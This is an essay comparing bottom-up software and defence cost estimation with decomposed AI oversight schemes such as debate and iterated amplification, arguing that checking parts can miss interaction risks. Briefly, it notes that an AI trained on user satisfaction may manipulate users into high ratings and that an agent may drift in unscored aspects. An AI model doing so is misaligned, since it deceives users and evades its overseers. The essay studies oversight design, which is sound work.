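# Why estimates built by summing subtasks run low, and what this means for decomposed AI oversight

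## Adding up parts, in project estimates and in AI oversight

People who plan large projects often list the pieces of work, estimate the cost of each and add up the estimates. Software companies and defence agencies both use this method, but a well-known weakness is that the list can leave out pieces of work. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have proposed a similar method for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for a person to judge. They would split the judgement into smaller ones, have people or other AI systems make those, and combine the answers. If this method has the same weakness, a supervisor could judge every part of an AI system's work correctly and still approve something dangerous, because the danger arises only from how the parts interact.

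### A small software project

Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* describes a project at the Norwegian branch of an international IT consultancy. The project's 11-page specification included six data-entry screens, three reports, and six interfaces for exchanging files with other computer systems. Suppose an estimator divides a similar project into the pieces the customer will see and allows, to use invented figures, 40 hours for each screen, 30 for each report, and 60 for each interface. The total is 240 + 90 + 360, or 690 hours. This is a bottom-up estimate, made by estimating the parts of a whole and adding the results.

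The programmers finish all fifteen parts and try to run them as one system. The screens store dates with the day first, but two of the interfaces read them with the year first. One report uses a database table that the programmer of one screen has since renamed. Somebody has to find these mismatches, decide which part to change, change it and rerun the tests. This work of joining finished parts and making them function together is called integration, and the 690 hours include none of it because it belongs to no single part.

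Some of this labour comes from plain mismatches like the date format, and some comes from interactions, which are effects that two or more parts have together but none has alone. Suppose one screen lets clerks type free notes about a customer, and one interface copies the full customer record to a partner company every night. Either is harmless alone, because without the interface the notes stay in the company's database, and without the notes a record holds only a name and an address. With both installed, the clerks' private remarks go to an outside firm, and nobody budgeted for the work of fixing this.

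Experienced estimators list the work of joining the parts as a separate item. The consultancy in Jørgensen's study used the same nine headings for most of its projects: administration, meetings, analysis, design, programming, database work, test, documentation and "installation/system integration". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, gives similar advice for government programmes. A work breakdown structure (WBS) is the formal list of a project's pieces. GAO's *Common WBS Elements* has an entry for integration, assembly, test and checkout beside the physical pieces, so that planners identify all the effort at the outset. The aircraft template in GAO's *Appendix VI* (2020) includes this entry twice, once for joining the airframe and the propulsion into an air vehicle, and once a level higher for joining the air vehicle to the rest of the aircraft system.

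Listing a task means someone has to estimate it, but the estimate can still be wrong. The *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025), from CAPE, the Pentagon's cost assessment office, gives examples of assumptions that can shape a programme's whole expected cost, and one is that off-the-shelf items "can be easily integrated". Organisations also differ in whether they count integration work at all. Jørgensen and Boehm's *Software Development Effort Estimation* lists hardware and software integration among the activities that one set of cost figures may include and another may leave out.

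An estimator can also make a top-down estimate, which puts a figure on the whole project without listing its parts, usually by comparison with similar finished projects. If the last system of about this size took 1,300 hours, this one will probably take about as long. The 1,300 hours include whatever integration the older project needed, even if nobody identified it as a separate task. The method depends on finding a project that really is similar and knowing how long it took.

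GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods* lists as an advantage of bottom-up estimates that estimators can tell exactly what the estimate includes and whether they overlooked anything. It also lists as a disadvantage that they can accidentally leave elements out. I think both are right, because a written list gives a reviewer something to check for gaps, but the reviewer still has to think of the missing item.

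### Why anyone would oversee AI by parts

To train an AI system on a task, developers need a way to tell good work from bad. For many tasks, a person can demonstrate the work or score it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or understand well enough to score, such as economic policy and the security of a large computer network. Developers could wait to see the results, but economic growth takes years to measure. They could instead score a substitute that is easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system trained hard on that score may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

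Size is only one reason AI work can be hard for humans to evaluate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) also lists extremely technical work, such as machine code, and actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

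A person may still be able to judge the pieces of such a task. Decomposed oversight means judging AI work by splitting the judgement into smaller questions and combining the answers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the general pattern in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Humans check the easier subtasks, then use those judgements to help judge the main task. Splitting is useful, they say, as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if it is still hard.

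### Four schemes

In factored cognition, many workers solve or judge a large task through small subtasks, each seeing only a limited context. Ought, a research organisation, ran experiments on the idea, and its *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate to 100 fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 copies to call on. Two layers of helpers supply about 2,500 hours of thinking, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes and only the person at the top needs to know the original question.

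Iterated amplification turns this into a training method. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of the current AI model and combining the subanswers into a final answer. The model then learns to produce that answer directly, and copies of the improved model answer the subquestions in the next round.

Recursive reward modelling starts from a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback to score behaviour as the user would. An agent then trains to earn high scores, and agents from earlier rounds help the user evaluate the next one. For an agent that writes novels, Leike and colleagues imagine assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose.

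In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who wins, often after examining one disputed step. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes in a very large range. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so the opponent picks a half to dispute. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

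The schemes are closely related. Ought treats factored cognition as a central part of iterated amplification, and Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that learns from rewards. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in debate a debater with a position to defend does.

All four need a step, called recombination, that turns answers to subtasks into an answer about the whole. In the prime-counting debate this step is addition, which gives the exact answer. There are 95 primes below 500 and 73 between 500 and 1,000, so there are 168 below 1,000. Christiano and colleagues give a much less simple example, a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the model compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs and search each design for risks. A human then decides how to weigh the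 findings, which takes value judgements as well as facts. Leike and colleagues also leave the combining to the user, and they insist that the split be exhaustive, because the agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in any direction. They suggest having one agent propose the list of things to assess and another criticise it for omissions.

The early experiments did little to test this step. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program to split them up. They say the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. Theoretical work on debate has gone further. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed an assumption that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long simulation,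 and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, continues this research.

### The same missing term

Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the true costs of a project's n parts, and J for the cost of everything that arises only from putting them together. The project then costs

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + J.

An estimator who adds up the parts but leaves out J will be off by J, even if the figure for every part is exact.

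An AI system is safe if each part is safe on its own and the parts create no danger together. An overseer who approves every part and then approves the whole has assumed the second condition, perhaps without noticing. That assumption can hide an interaction risk, a danger that is present in the combined system but in none of its parts alone. The clerks' notes are an example. Suppose an AI system had written the software, and one reviewer had checked the screen while another checked the interface. Both could have had good reasons to approve their piece, and the notes would still have gone to the partner company.

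However, a project estimate is a quantity, which can be slightly or badly low, while a verdict of "safe" is either right or wrong. The consultancy's own bottom-up estimate for the project with six screens was 1,251 hours, about 7% short of the 1,340 hours the work took. Errors in a sum can also cancel, since too many hours for the screens may make up for integration work that nobody listed, and an estimator who suspects a gap can add a reserve. In oversight, fourteen correct approvals do not offset a leak that involves the fifteenth piece, and there is no obvious way to add a reserve to a verdict.

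A verdict assembled from parts can also be wrong by calling a safe system unsafe. A screen that accepts any input looks unsafe to a reviewer who cannot see that the database behind it rejects bad entries. The line between quantity and verdict is not perfectly sharp, since Bowkis and colleagues want the final safety assessment to be a probability, which can be somewhat too high or too low. But whoever decides whether to deploy the system must still turn that probability into a yes or no.

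Integration work left off a task list stays the same until someone discovers it, but an AI system in training adapts to whatever earns a good score. Leike and colleagues warn that its behaviour may therefore drift in aspects that no one scores.

Both halves of the comparison can be tested, including the claim that sums run low. J can be negative, for instance when six screens share one routine that the estimator has counted six times. The consultancy's bottom-up estimate for a second project, with 14 screens, one report and four interfaces, was too high, at 824 hours for work that took 766. Two projects are too few to settle the question, and Jørgensen found only two earlier empirical studies that compared the methods for software, and their results disagreed. In several other experiments, people who estimated a task in pieces gave a higher total than people who estimated it whole.

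In AI oversight, safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but it doesn't follow that overseers often miss interaction risks in practice, or that a human weighing the subanswers or an opponent in a debate would fail to catch them. The subtasks can also include a question about the whole. In the transit example, one subtask is to look for "any risks or possible problems with each design", which serves the same purpose as "system integration" on the consultancy's list. How much that question helps depends on whether the worker who receives it can see enough of the design to answer it.

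## Why a sum of subtask estimates can fall short: the arithmetic

A bottom-up estimate can turn out low because the estimator added the wrong kind of number, left work off the list, or ignored the effects that parts have on each other. Even when the hours are right, the finish date can slip because some parts have to wait for others. The overrun alone is not enough to identify the cause. The cause matters for AI oversight because a project can overrun badly even when the list is complete and no part affects another, whereas a reviewer who approves a dangerous system part by part has overlooked an item or an interaction.

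### Skewed durations

Suppose a drive to work takes 30 minutes on three days out of five and 60 minutes on the other two, with no pattern to which days are slow. The most likely time for one drive is 30 minutes, so adding the most likely times for two drives gives 60 minutes. The chance that both take 30 minutes is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance of one fast and one slow drive is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, and the chance of two slow ones is 16%. So the most likely total is 90 minutes. The sum falls 30 minutes short of that, even though it includes both drives and neither affects the other.

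*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) works through a more realistic version with a distribution of 1,000 drives. The most likely time, at the distribution's peak, is about 30 minutes. The median, which half the drives exceed, is 37 minutes. The mean is 40 minutes because the occasional very slow drive pulls it up. Someone who makes the trip 200 times a year would predict a total of 6,000 minutes by adding most likely times, 7,400 by adding medians and 8,000 by adding means. To test these predictions, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen drew 200 drives at random from the distribution, added up their times, and repeated this 1,000 times. The totals centred on about 8,000 minutes, and none came close to 6,000.

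The mean of a total equals the sum of the means of its parts. Imagine a table of a thousand similar projects, with a row for each project and a column for each task. The average of the row totals equals the sum of the column averages, because both are the sum of every number in the table divided by a thousand. Modes and medians don't generally add up this way. Suppose a drive usually takes 30 minutes. Then 200 drives would total 6,000 minutes only if shorter drives made up for every one that took an hour, and a 30-minute drive can't get much shorter.

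Most durations have this lopsided shape, with a long tail on the slow side, because a task can't take less than zero hours but has no upper limit. Slow stretches also last longer than fast ones, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate with a lap of a running track in the wind. If a runner covers 5 metres a second in still air, 4 against the wind and 6 with it, the two 100-metre straights take 25 and 16.7 seconds, a total of 1.7 seconds more than in still air. Delays also expose a project to further delays. The builders of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona started in 1883 and were still working when the Spanish Civil War and two world wars broke out.

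The effect is large even for a small project. Suppose it has ten tasks, and the time for each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen find that this shape fits most typical time data. Let the median m be 10 hours and let σ, which sets the spread, be 0.6. Each task then has about a 12% chance of taking more than 20 hours and the same chance of taking less than 5. The slow outcome costs at least 10 extra hours, while the fast one can never save more than 10. The three central values are

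- most likely value: m × e^(−σ²) = 10 × e^(−0.36) ≈ 7 hours
- median: m = 10 hours
- mean: m × e^(σ²/2) = 10 × e^(0.18) ≈ 12 hours.

Across all ten tasks, the most likely values add up to 70 hours, the medians to 100 and the means to 120. If the task times vary independently, the most likely total is about 110 hours, and the chance of finishing within 70 hours is less than 1%. An estimator who gave the correct most likely value for every task would still underestimate the average total by 50 hours.

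GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* describes a larger case, in which a programme is buying 32 uncrewed aircraft and analysts give a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven items. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion, but GAO's simulation gives only about a 15% chance that this will be enough. An even chance requires $2.61 billion, and an 80% chance requires $2.79 billion. The gap doesn't come from leaving out integration, which is one of the seven items. Software will most likely cost $35.5 million per aircraft, but it could cost $3.2 million less or $17 million more. If each item has a triangular distribution, a common choice in such simulations, the mean total is about $2.63 billion, and software accounts for almost nine tenths of the difference between that and $2.47 billion.

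Because of the long tail, a project can overrun even when more of its task estimates are too high than too low. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an IT project with records for 443 tasks. The estimates were too high for 215 tasks and too low for 196, but the tasks together took 3,130 hours, 15% more than the predicted 2,723. A task estimated at 30 hours runs over by 270 hours if it takes ten times as long as estimated, but saves only 27 hours if it takes a tenth of the time.

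Adding the wrong kind of number can also make a total too high, and experienced professionals make both kinds of mistake. *When 2 + 2 should be 5* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2022) points out that if an estimator gives each task a figure that it has a 90% chance of staying under, the sum of those figures does not have a 90% chance of being enough. In the ten-task project, each of these figures is about 22 hours, and they add up to 216. If the tasks are independent, about 153 hours would be enough nine times out of ten, because ten tasks rarely all go badly at once.

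The obvious remedy is to estimate means, but a mean is hard to judge directly. Planners who use PERT, a standard project-planning technique, calculate it as (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. This works fairly well if the range is wide enough. For one of the ten tasks, a range that contains 98% of outcomes runs from about 2.5 to 40 hours, and the formula gives 11.8 hours, close to the true mean of 12. However, people tend to give ranges that are much too narrow. In one study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, students gave ranges meant to contain the actual time in 98% of cases, but only 57% did. For the task here, a range that contains 57% of outcomes runs from about 6 to 16 hours. The formula then gives 8.4 hours, and the ten tasks add up to 84, which closes only 14 hours of the 50-hour gap.

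### Tasks that run late together

The table of a thousand projects also shows that means add up whether or not the tasks are independent. Dependence changes the spread of the total. Anderson and Cherwonik (1997) simulate the cost of a missile guidance unit with two parts, a seeker and a processor, in *Cost Estimating Risk and Cost Estimating Uncertainty Guidelines*. The parts' mean costs are $16,270 and $16,830, and the mean total is exactly their sum, $33,100. Their standard deviations, which measure spread, are $3,370 and $4,640, but the total's is only $5,710, because a high cost for one part often coincides with a low cost for the other.

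This partial cancelling weakens when the parts share a cause of trouble. National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* lists common management, staff and work processes among such causes, along with hidden coupling, where one event raises the cost of several items. If n tasks each have standard deviation s and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

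s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

In the ten-task project, each task's standard deviation, s, is 7.9 hours. The total's standard deviation is 25 hours if the tasks are independent, 48 if the correlation between them is 0.3, and 79 if they are perfectly correlated. The mean total is 120 hours in all three cases, but the chance of needing more than 200 hours rises from less than 1% with independent tasks to 12% with perfectly correlated ones.

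If task times move in lockstep, so that every task takes its most likely time whenever one does, the most likely total is the sum of those times, 70 hours. An estimate of 70 hours would still be 50 hours below the average total.

All of this can happen without one part interfering with another. If the same inexperienced programmer does all ten tasks, all of them may run late even though the finished parts work perfectly together.

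### Work missing from the list

A sum of accurate mean estimates is still too low if the list of subtasks omits some of the work. Jones writes in *Estimating Software Costs* that quality assurance, technical writing and integration together can take more than 25% of the effort on a software project. Planners who estimate by hand often ignore or underestimate this work because they divide the project into phases, such as requirements and programming, and these three kinds of work are not phases.

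If S is the sum of the listed work and f is the share of the whole project that is missing from the list, the true total is S / (1 − f). When a quarter of the work is missing, the project takes a third more time than the sum, so a project with 900 listed hours takes 1,200. Planners who know their usual f can correct for it. The bottom-up method, as Jørgensen defines it, allows them to add a budget for unexpected activities to the sum.

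Formula-based estimates can have a similar problem. Wang, Shernoff and colleagues note that the main cost models for software and hardware mostly predict the effort for individual components, from measures such as lines of code or weight. The models include factors for joining a component to the main product, but the design, integration and testing of the overall system are an afterthought.

Integration's share of the effort seems to grow with project size, so a fixed percentage would also be wrong for many projects. In COCOMO II, a model that predicts software effort from the amount of code, integration and testing take 19% of the effort on an average system of 2,000 lines and 31% on one of 512,000 lines (*COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000). These figures include tests that even a one-piece program would need, and the manual calls them provisional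 because the model's developers had not yet collected enough data on how effort divides between phases. If they are roughly right, a firm that bases its percentage on small projects will allow too little for a large one.

### Interactions between parts

Integration could take a growing share of the work as the number of parts increases, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Each of n parts can pair with n − 1 others, and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Going from ten parts to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Some problems may appear only when three parts interact, and ten parts have 120 combinations of three.

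Suppose each of the 45 pairs in the ten-task project has a 20% chance of a mismatch that takes 4 hours to repair. On average, nine pairs will need repair, which adds 9 × 4 = 36 hours. The mean total rises from 120 to 156 hours, more than twice the 70 hours obtained by summing the most likely values. With twenty tasks of the same kind, the average would be about 240 hours for the tasks and 152 for repairs, so repairs would rise from 23% to 39% of the total.

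A 36-hour line for integration covers the repairs on average, so the estimator doesn't need to know which nine pairs will clash. An estimate that includes this line should not count the repairs again.

Assuming that any part can clash with any other is pessimistic, because in a well-organised system most pairs of parts never exchange data or share resources. If each part interacts with only three others, ten parts have 15 interacting pairs and twenty have 30, so doubling the number of parts only doubles the repair work. How fast interactions grow therefore depends on the design as well as the number of parts.

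COCOMO II puts a figure on this growth. Its developers fitted it to 161 projects, and its basic formula is

effort = 2.94 × (size)^E,

where effort is in person-months of 152 hours and size is in thousands of lines of code. The full formula also multiplies by factors for such things as the programmers' ability, which all equal 1 for an average project. If the exponent E is 1, doubling the size doubles the effort. Above 1, it more than doubles the effort. The manual gives two main reasons for an exponent above 1: larger teams spend more time communicating, and a part of a large system needs extra work to design, maintain, integrate and test its connections to the rest.

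The exponent E starts at 0.91 and rises with five ratings, which cover how unfamiliar the product is, how rigid the requirements are, how much of the design and its risks remain unsettled, how badly the people cooperate, and how immature the organisation's working methods are. Average ratings add 0.19, so E is about 1.10. A system of 100,000 lines then needs 2.94 × 100^1.10, or about 465 person-months. A separate system of 10,000 lines needs about 37, so ten of them need about 370. Adding up ten independent estimates would therefore put the large system about 95 person-months too low.

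The result depends heavily on the exponent. The manual's example for an average 100,000-line project uses 1.15, although the manual's average ratings give an exponent of 1.10.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | One system of 100,000 lines (person-months) | Ten separate systems of 10,000 lines (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | All five ratings at their best | 194 | 239 |
| 1.00 | Effort in proportion to size | 294 | 294 |
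| 1.10 | All five ratings average | 465 | 370 |
| 1.15 | The manual's worked example | 587 | 415 |
| 1.23 | All five ratings at their worst | 832 | 495 |

At an exponent of 0.91, the sum is too high. This can happen when a large project buys tools and administration once, while ten small projects would each have to buy their own. The manual says that such savings are generally hard to achieve. These are all predictions from a formula, and they don't show whether the records of finished projects support an exponent above 1.

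The shortfall also depends on how finely the estimator divides the system. With an exponent of 1.10, dividing the 100,000 lines into twenty pieces gives a total of 345 person-months, and dividing them into a hundred gives 294. The total falls because each further division moves some work from inside a piece to between pieces, where no estimate includes it. The USC Center for Software Engineering advises against adding up separate estimates because this "would ignore effort due to integration of the components". For a system with several components, its method adds their sizes first and applies the exponent to the total. The estimator then divides the resulting effort among the components in proportion to their size, adjusts each share for that component's difficulties, and adds up the adjusted shares.

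With an exponent of 1.10, effort grows much more slowly than the number of pairs of parts. Going from ten parts to twenty multiplies the pairs by 4.2, but doubling the size of a system under COCOMO II multiplies the effort by only 2.14. Much of the work takes place inside the parts, and few of the possible pairs need attention.

Managers may also be able to lower the exponent. Boehm and Royce, in *Ada COCOMO and the Ada Process Model*, start from an earlier version of the formula with an exponent of 1.20 for demanding real-time software, where doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.30. They blame much of the extra effort on large teams working in parallel on intertwined tasks that nobody has fully defined or prepared for integration. N people who must settle an issue together have N(N − 1)/2 lines of communication, the same formula as for pairs of parts. Their remedy is to keep the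 design team small until it has written down how the main parts connect, in a form a computer can check, and has dealt with the major risks. By the time the other programmers join to build the parts, the small team has in effect done much of the integration work. For a project that follows the method fully, they set the exponent at 1.04, which cuts the predicted effort for 100,000 instructions from 703 person-months to 336.

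Interactions can also make later parts take more effort than earlier ones. When a team delivers software in stages, each new stage can break something in the stages before it, and the team has more to integrate and test. Boehm (2017) represents this as a percentage drop in productivity from each stage to the next. If the drop is 10%, five stages of equal size take 1, 1.11, 1.23, 1.37 and 1.52 times the effort of the first. The total is 6.2 times the effort of the first stage, so a manager who measured that stage and multiplied by five would underestimate the total by about 20%.

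### Waiting

Estimating the finish date is a separate problem, because a project with parallel parts isn't finished until its last part is. If ten parts each have an even chance of being ready on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten are ready on time is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. For the whole project to have an even chance of finishing on time, each part would need about a 93% chance.

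Schedulers call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building whose electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a heating test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. GAO also describes the schedule for the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter, in which 57 activities fed directly into the ship's preliminary delivery. Even if each activity independently had a 99% chance of being on time, there would be only a 56% chance that all of them were. The programme office had done no schedule risk analysis because the contract did not require one, and the delivery was already five days behind.

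Shared causes of delay improve these odds. If the ten parts are always either all late or all on time, they are all on time in half of cases. So dependence between tasks raises the chance of a very large total cost, but also the chance that parallel parts are all ready on the planned day.

Waiting does not in itself add work. If ten people each take one task from the ten-task project and start together, the work still averages 120 hours in total. Each person has an even chance of finishing within 10 hours, but it takes about 25 hours to reach an even chance that all ten have finished. If the early finishers move on to other projects, the wait delays completion without adding hours. If all ten charge their time to this project until the last task is done, the total comes to about 250 hours.

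## Experiments on people who estimate by parts

People making a bottom-up estimate may judge small tasks differently from large ones. If they usually allow too much time for small tasks, the excess could make up for work that nobody listed. Experimental results are mixed. When software professionals estimated real projects, their bottom-up totals were about the same as their top-down estimates, or lower. But in psychology experiments with tasks lasting a few minutes, people's estimates for the parts usually added up to more than their estimates for the whole task.

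### Seven teams and two software projects

Jørgensen paid the Norwegian consultancy to supply seven estimation teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers. They first estimated the project with six screens, which had taken 1,340 hours to complete, and then the one with 14 screens, which had taken 766. Four teams estimated the first project bottom-up and the second top-down, and the other three did the reverse. None of the teams knew anything about either project beforehand. Each member read the specification alone for half an hour, and then the team had about 90 minutes to agree on a bottom-up estimate, or 60 minutes for a top-down one. Bottom-up estimates had to use the company's nine headings, so they all included a line for system integration.

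The mean error in the table is the average distance from the actual hours, in either direction, as a percentage of the actual hours.

| Actual hours | Method | The teams' estimates (hours) | Mean estimate | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 | Bottom-up | 1,054; 1,152; 1,496; 1,920 | 1,406 | 23% |
| 1,340 | Top-down | 540; 1,500; 2,200 | 1,413 | 45% |
| 766 | Bottom-up | 760; 1,070; 1,168 | 999 | 31% |
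| 766 | Top-down | 860; 960; 1,344; 1,600 | 1,191 | 55% |

(The article's text gives the last mean estimate as 1,091 hours, but the four estimates average 1,191.)

The bottom-up estimates were more accurate for both projects. For the larger project, the two methods gave almost the same average, and the bottom-up estimates were more accurate only because they were less scattered. For the smaller project, the average bottom-up estimate was 30% too high and the average top-down estimate was 55% too high.

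Overall, four of the seven bottom-up estimates and six of the seven top-down estimates were too high. Jørgensen suggests that this happened because both projects were smaller than most of the company's work. An estimator who is unsure will reasonably lean towards the size of a typical project, which was too large here. When estimators tend to aim too high, forgetting a task brings their total closer to the truth, so some of the accuracy of the bottom-up estimates may come from omissions.

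The top-down teams were told to compare the new project with earlier ones. Three of the seven could not think of a similar project, and two others thought of one but couldn't remember how many hours it had taken. The company's database of past projects didn't help anyone. The two teams that remembered both a similar project and its hours were each off by 12%, while the other five were off by 67% on average. The bottom-up estimates were off by 26% on average, so comparing with a similar project may be more accurate than summing parts, although two teams are very little evidence. Jørgensen advises estimating bottom-up unless the estimators know of very similar projects.

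The top-down method also had disadvantages in this experiment. All the participants had estimated bottom-up before, but most were not used to estimating top-down, and they had less time for it. Several teams that found no comparable project went back to estimating pieces, against their instructions. Because there were so few teams, Jørgensen did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

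Jørgensen filmed the teams' discussions, transcribed them and sorted the text by topic. When teams worked bottom-up, 49% of their words were about understanding the specification, compared with 31% when they worked top-down. Another 16% were about estimating the programming, and only 7% were about directly estimating everything else, including analysis, design, testing, management and documentation. The remaining discussion was mostly about the total, including adding up the figures, asking what the team had forgotten, and setting the hours for some activities as a proportion of the hours for others. Some teams estimated the programming first and then set the other activities as proportions of it.

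Even the programming estimates often had little visible basis. One project leader suggested 40 hours for eight user screens, and the developer replied that each screen would need a day or perhaps two. The leader then proposed 14 hours a screen, or 112 in total, and they settled on 100. Neither mentioned a screen they had built before. Jørgensen had seen the same thing in ordinary projects and thinks it is typical.

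These discussions suggest that giving integration its own heading doesn't make a team think much about it. Suppose a team expects 500 hours of programming and allows a tenth of that for joining the parts. It will write down 50 hours whether the project's six interfaces use the same date format or six different ones. A percentage like this may be about right on average for a company's usual projects, but it doesn't reflect how well the parts of this project fit together.

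### Estimators who chose their own method

Moløkken-Østvold (2004), in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*, describes an experiment in which bottom-up estimates did worse. Twenty employees of a web-development company each spent up to an hour alone estimating a project from a customer's two-page specification. The project was real and later took 2,365 hours, more than any of the 20 had estimated.

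The participants could estimate however they liked. The researchers classed ten of them as working bottom-up and seven as top-down, based on the participants' notes and a video of a later group discussion. The median bottom-up estimate was 937 hours, or 40% of the actual figure, and the median top-down estimate was 1,260 hours, or 53%. This difference could easily be chance, since a gap at least this large would appear in about 44% of such experiments even if the method made no difference.

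Letting people choose their method is also a problem, because the choice was related to their jobs. Eight of the ten project managers and developers worked bottom-up, but only two of the ten designers and customer managers did. The project managers and developers estimated 830 hours on average, and the designers and customer managers estimated 1,345, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Moløkken-Østvold offers an explanation unrelated to adding up parts. The company judged developers partly on speed, so a low estimate made them look competent. It judged designers on the quality of their designs, so they had a reason to ask for more time.

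Some evidence still suggests that forgotten work played a part. Four people in the technical group and one in the other group wrote that their estimates were lower than their colleagues' partly because they had left out activities. The company's chief project manager also named forgotten activities as the main source of over-optimism.

The two experiments may have produced different results because Jørgensen's estimators had more help. They worked in teams of two or three, with specifications of 11 and 14 pages and a compulsory list of headings. The web developers worked alone from a two-page specification with no list, so they could more easily overlook a whole category of work. But this can't be the full explanation, because the top-down estimates of the web project were also far too low.

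In a third study, *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) ran two experiments in which students who were advanced programmers estimated how long they would need for whole programming projects and for the subtasks. Some estimates were too optimistic and some too pessimistic. The students also gave ranges, and almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of what they had thought possible. Splitting the task did not widen these ranges, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits first helped.

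Later researchers describe Connolly and Dean's results in different ways. According to Jørgensen, splitting the task improved accuracy in one experiment and made no difference in the other. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, list the study among those in which splitting was not effective. Roy, Burns and Radzevick, in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation*, list it among those in which splitting led to longer estimates and reduced underestimation. Connolly and Dean conclude only that the best level of detail may depend on the task, the person and how the question is asked. Their study is therefore poor support for any general claim that sums run low or high.

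### Tasks that take minutes

In *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, Forsyth and Burt (2006) gave 40 students six office tasks, each designed to take between three and eight minutes: proofreading three pages, delivering eight letters, finding out the conditions on four rivers by telephone, subtracting five bills from an account, buying a chocolate bar and putting 20 job applications in alphabetical order. Half the students allotted a separate time to each of the first three tasks and one overall time to the last three. The other half did the opposite. All the students then did the tasks while a researcher discreetly timed them. Most of the estimates were too high, and single estimates for three tasks were more accurate than three separate ones.

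Forsyth and Burt attribute this to rounding, since people tend to answer in multiples of five minutes. Someone who expects three tasks to take 4 minutes each may allow 5 minutes for each, or 15 in total, but only 10 for all three together. The correct total is 12, so the separate estimates give the larger error.

In 2008 the same researchers published three experiments, which may include the one with the office tasks. In all three, the subtask times added up to significantly more than the time people allowed for the whole task. In the third, people marked a point on a time line instead of stating a number, so they had no number to round. The gap remained, which suggests that rounding is not the main cause.

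A better explanation is that people's errors depend on the length of the task. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate tasks of less than 2 minutes and underestimate long ones, whether they were remembering or predicting the duration. Dividing a long task into short ones therefore brings each part closer to the lengths that people tend to overestimate.

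Forsyth and Burt's evidence suggests that the pattern continues for much longer tasks. In the studies covered by an earlier review, which they revisited, people had underestimated 10 of the 18 tasks that took less than an hour, but 11 of the 13 that took between 1 and 55 days. The task length at which people switch from overestimating to underestimating varies, since the consultancy's teams overestimated projects of several hundred hours. It seems to depend partly on what size of task the estimator is used to.

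Raising a time estimate makes it more accurate only if it would otherwise have been too low. In one experiment with six office tasks, splitting made estimates less accurate. Single estimates for groups of three tasks were 2% and 5% too high, while the sums of separate estimates were 9% and 10% too high. Splitting improved accuracy in another experiment, where single estimates were 13% and 26% too low. The sum was exactly right on average for one set of tasks and 8% too low for the other.

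A person's estimates for the parts of a task can add up to more than their estimate for the whole, even when they give one right after the other. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song and a news report, each about three minutes long, and fill in a questionnaire in between. The participants then estimated how long each part had taken and, immediately afterwards, how long the whole study had taken. Their estimates for the parts added up to about 19% more than the parts had actually taken, while their estimates for the whole were typically about 15% too low. The whole should have been the larger figure, because it also included time for reading instructions. The participants were judging time that had already passed, and they were told what the parts were, so the gap must come from how people judge short and long periods, not from being reminded of a forgotten step.

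Splitting a task does not always raise the total estimate. Forsyth and Burt describe a 1997 experiment by Byram in which people predicted how long they would need to build a computer stand. The median estimates were 25 minutes for the table, 15 for the keyboard tray and 15 for the monitor stand, but 60 for the whole job. The parts add up to 55 minutes, slightly less than the estimate for the whole. Medians need not add up exactly, but these show no sign that splitting raised the total. The job took about 70 minutes on average, so both figures were too low.

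### Reminding people of the parts

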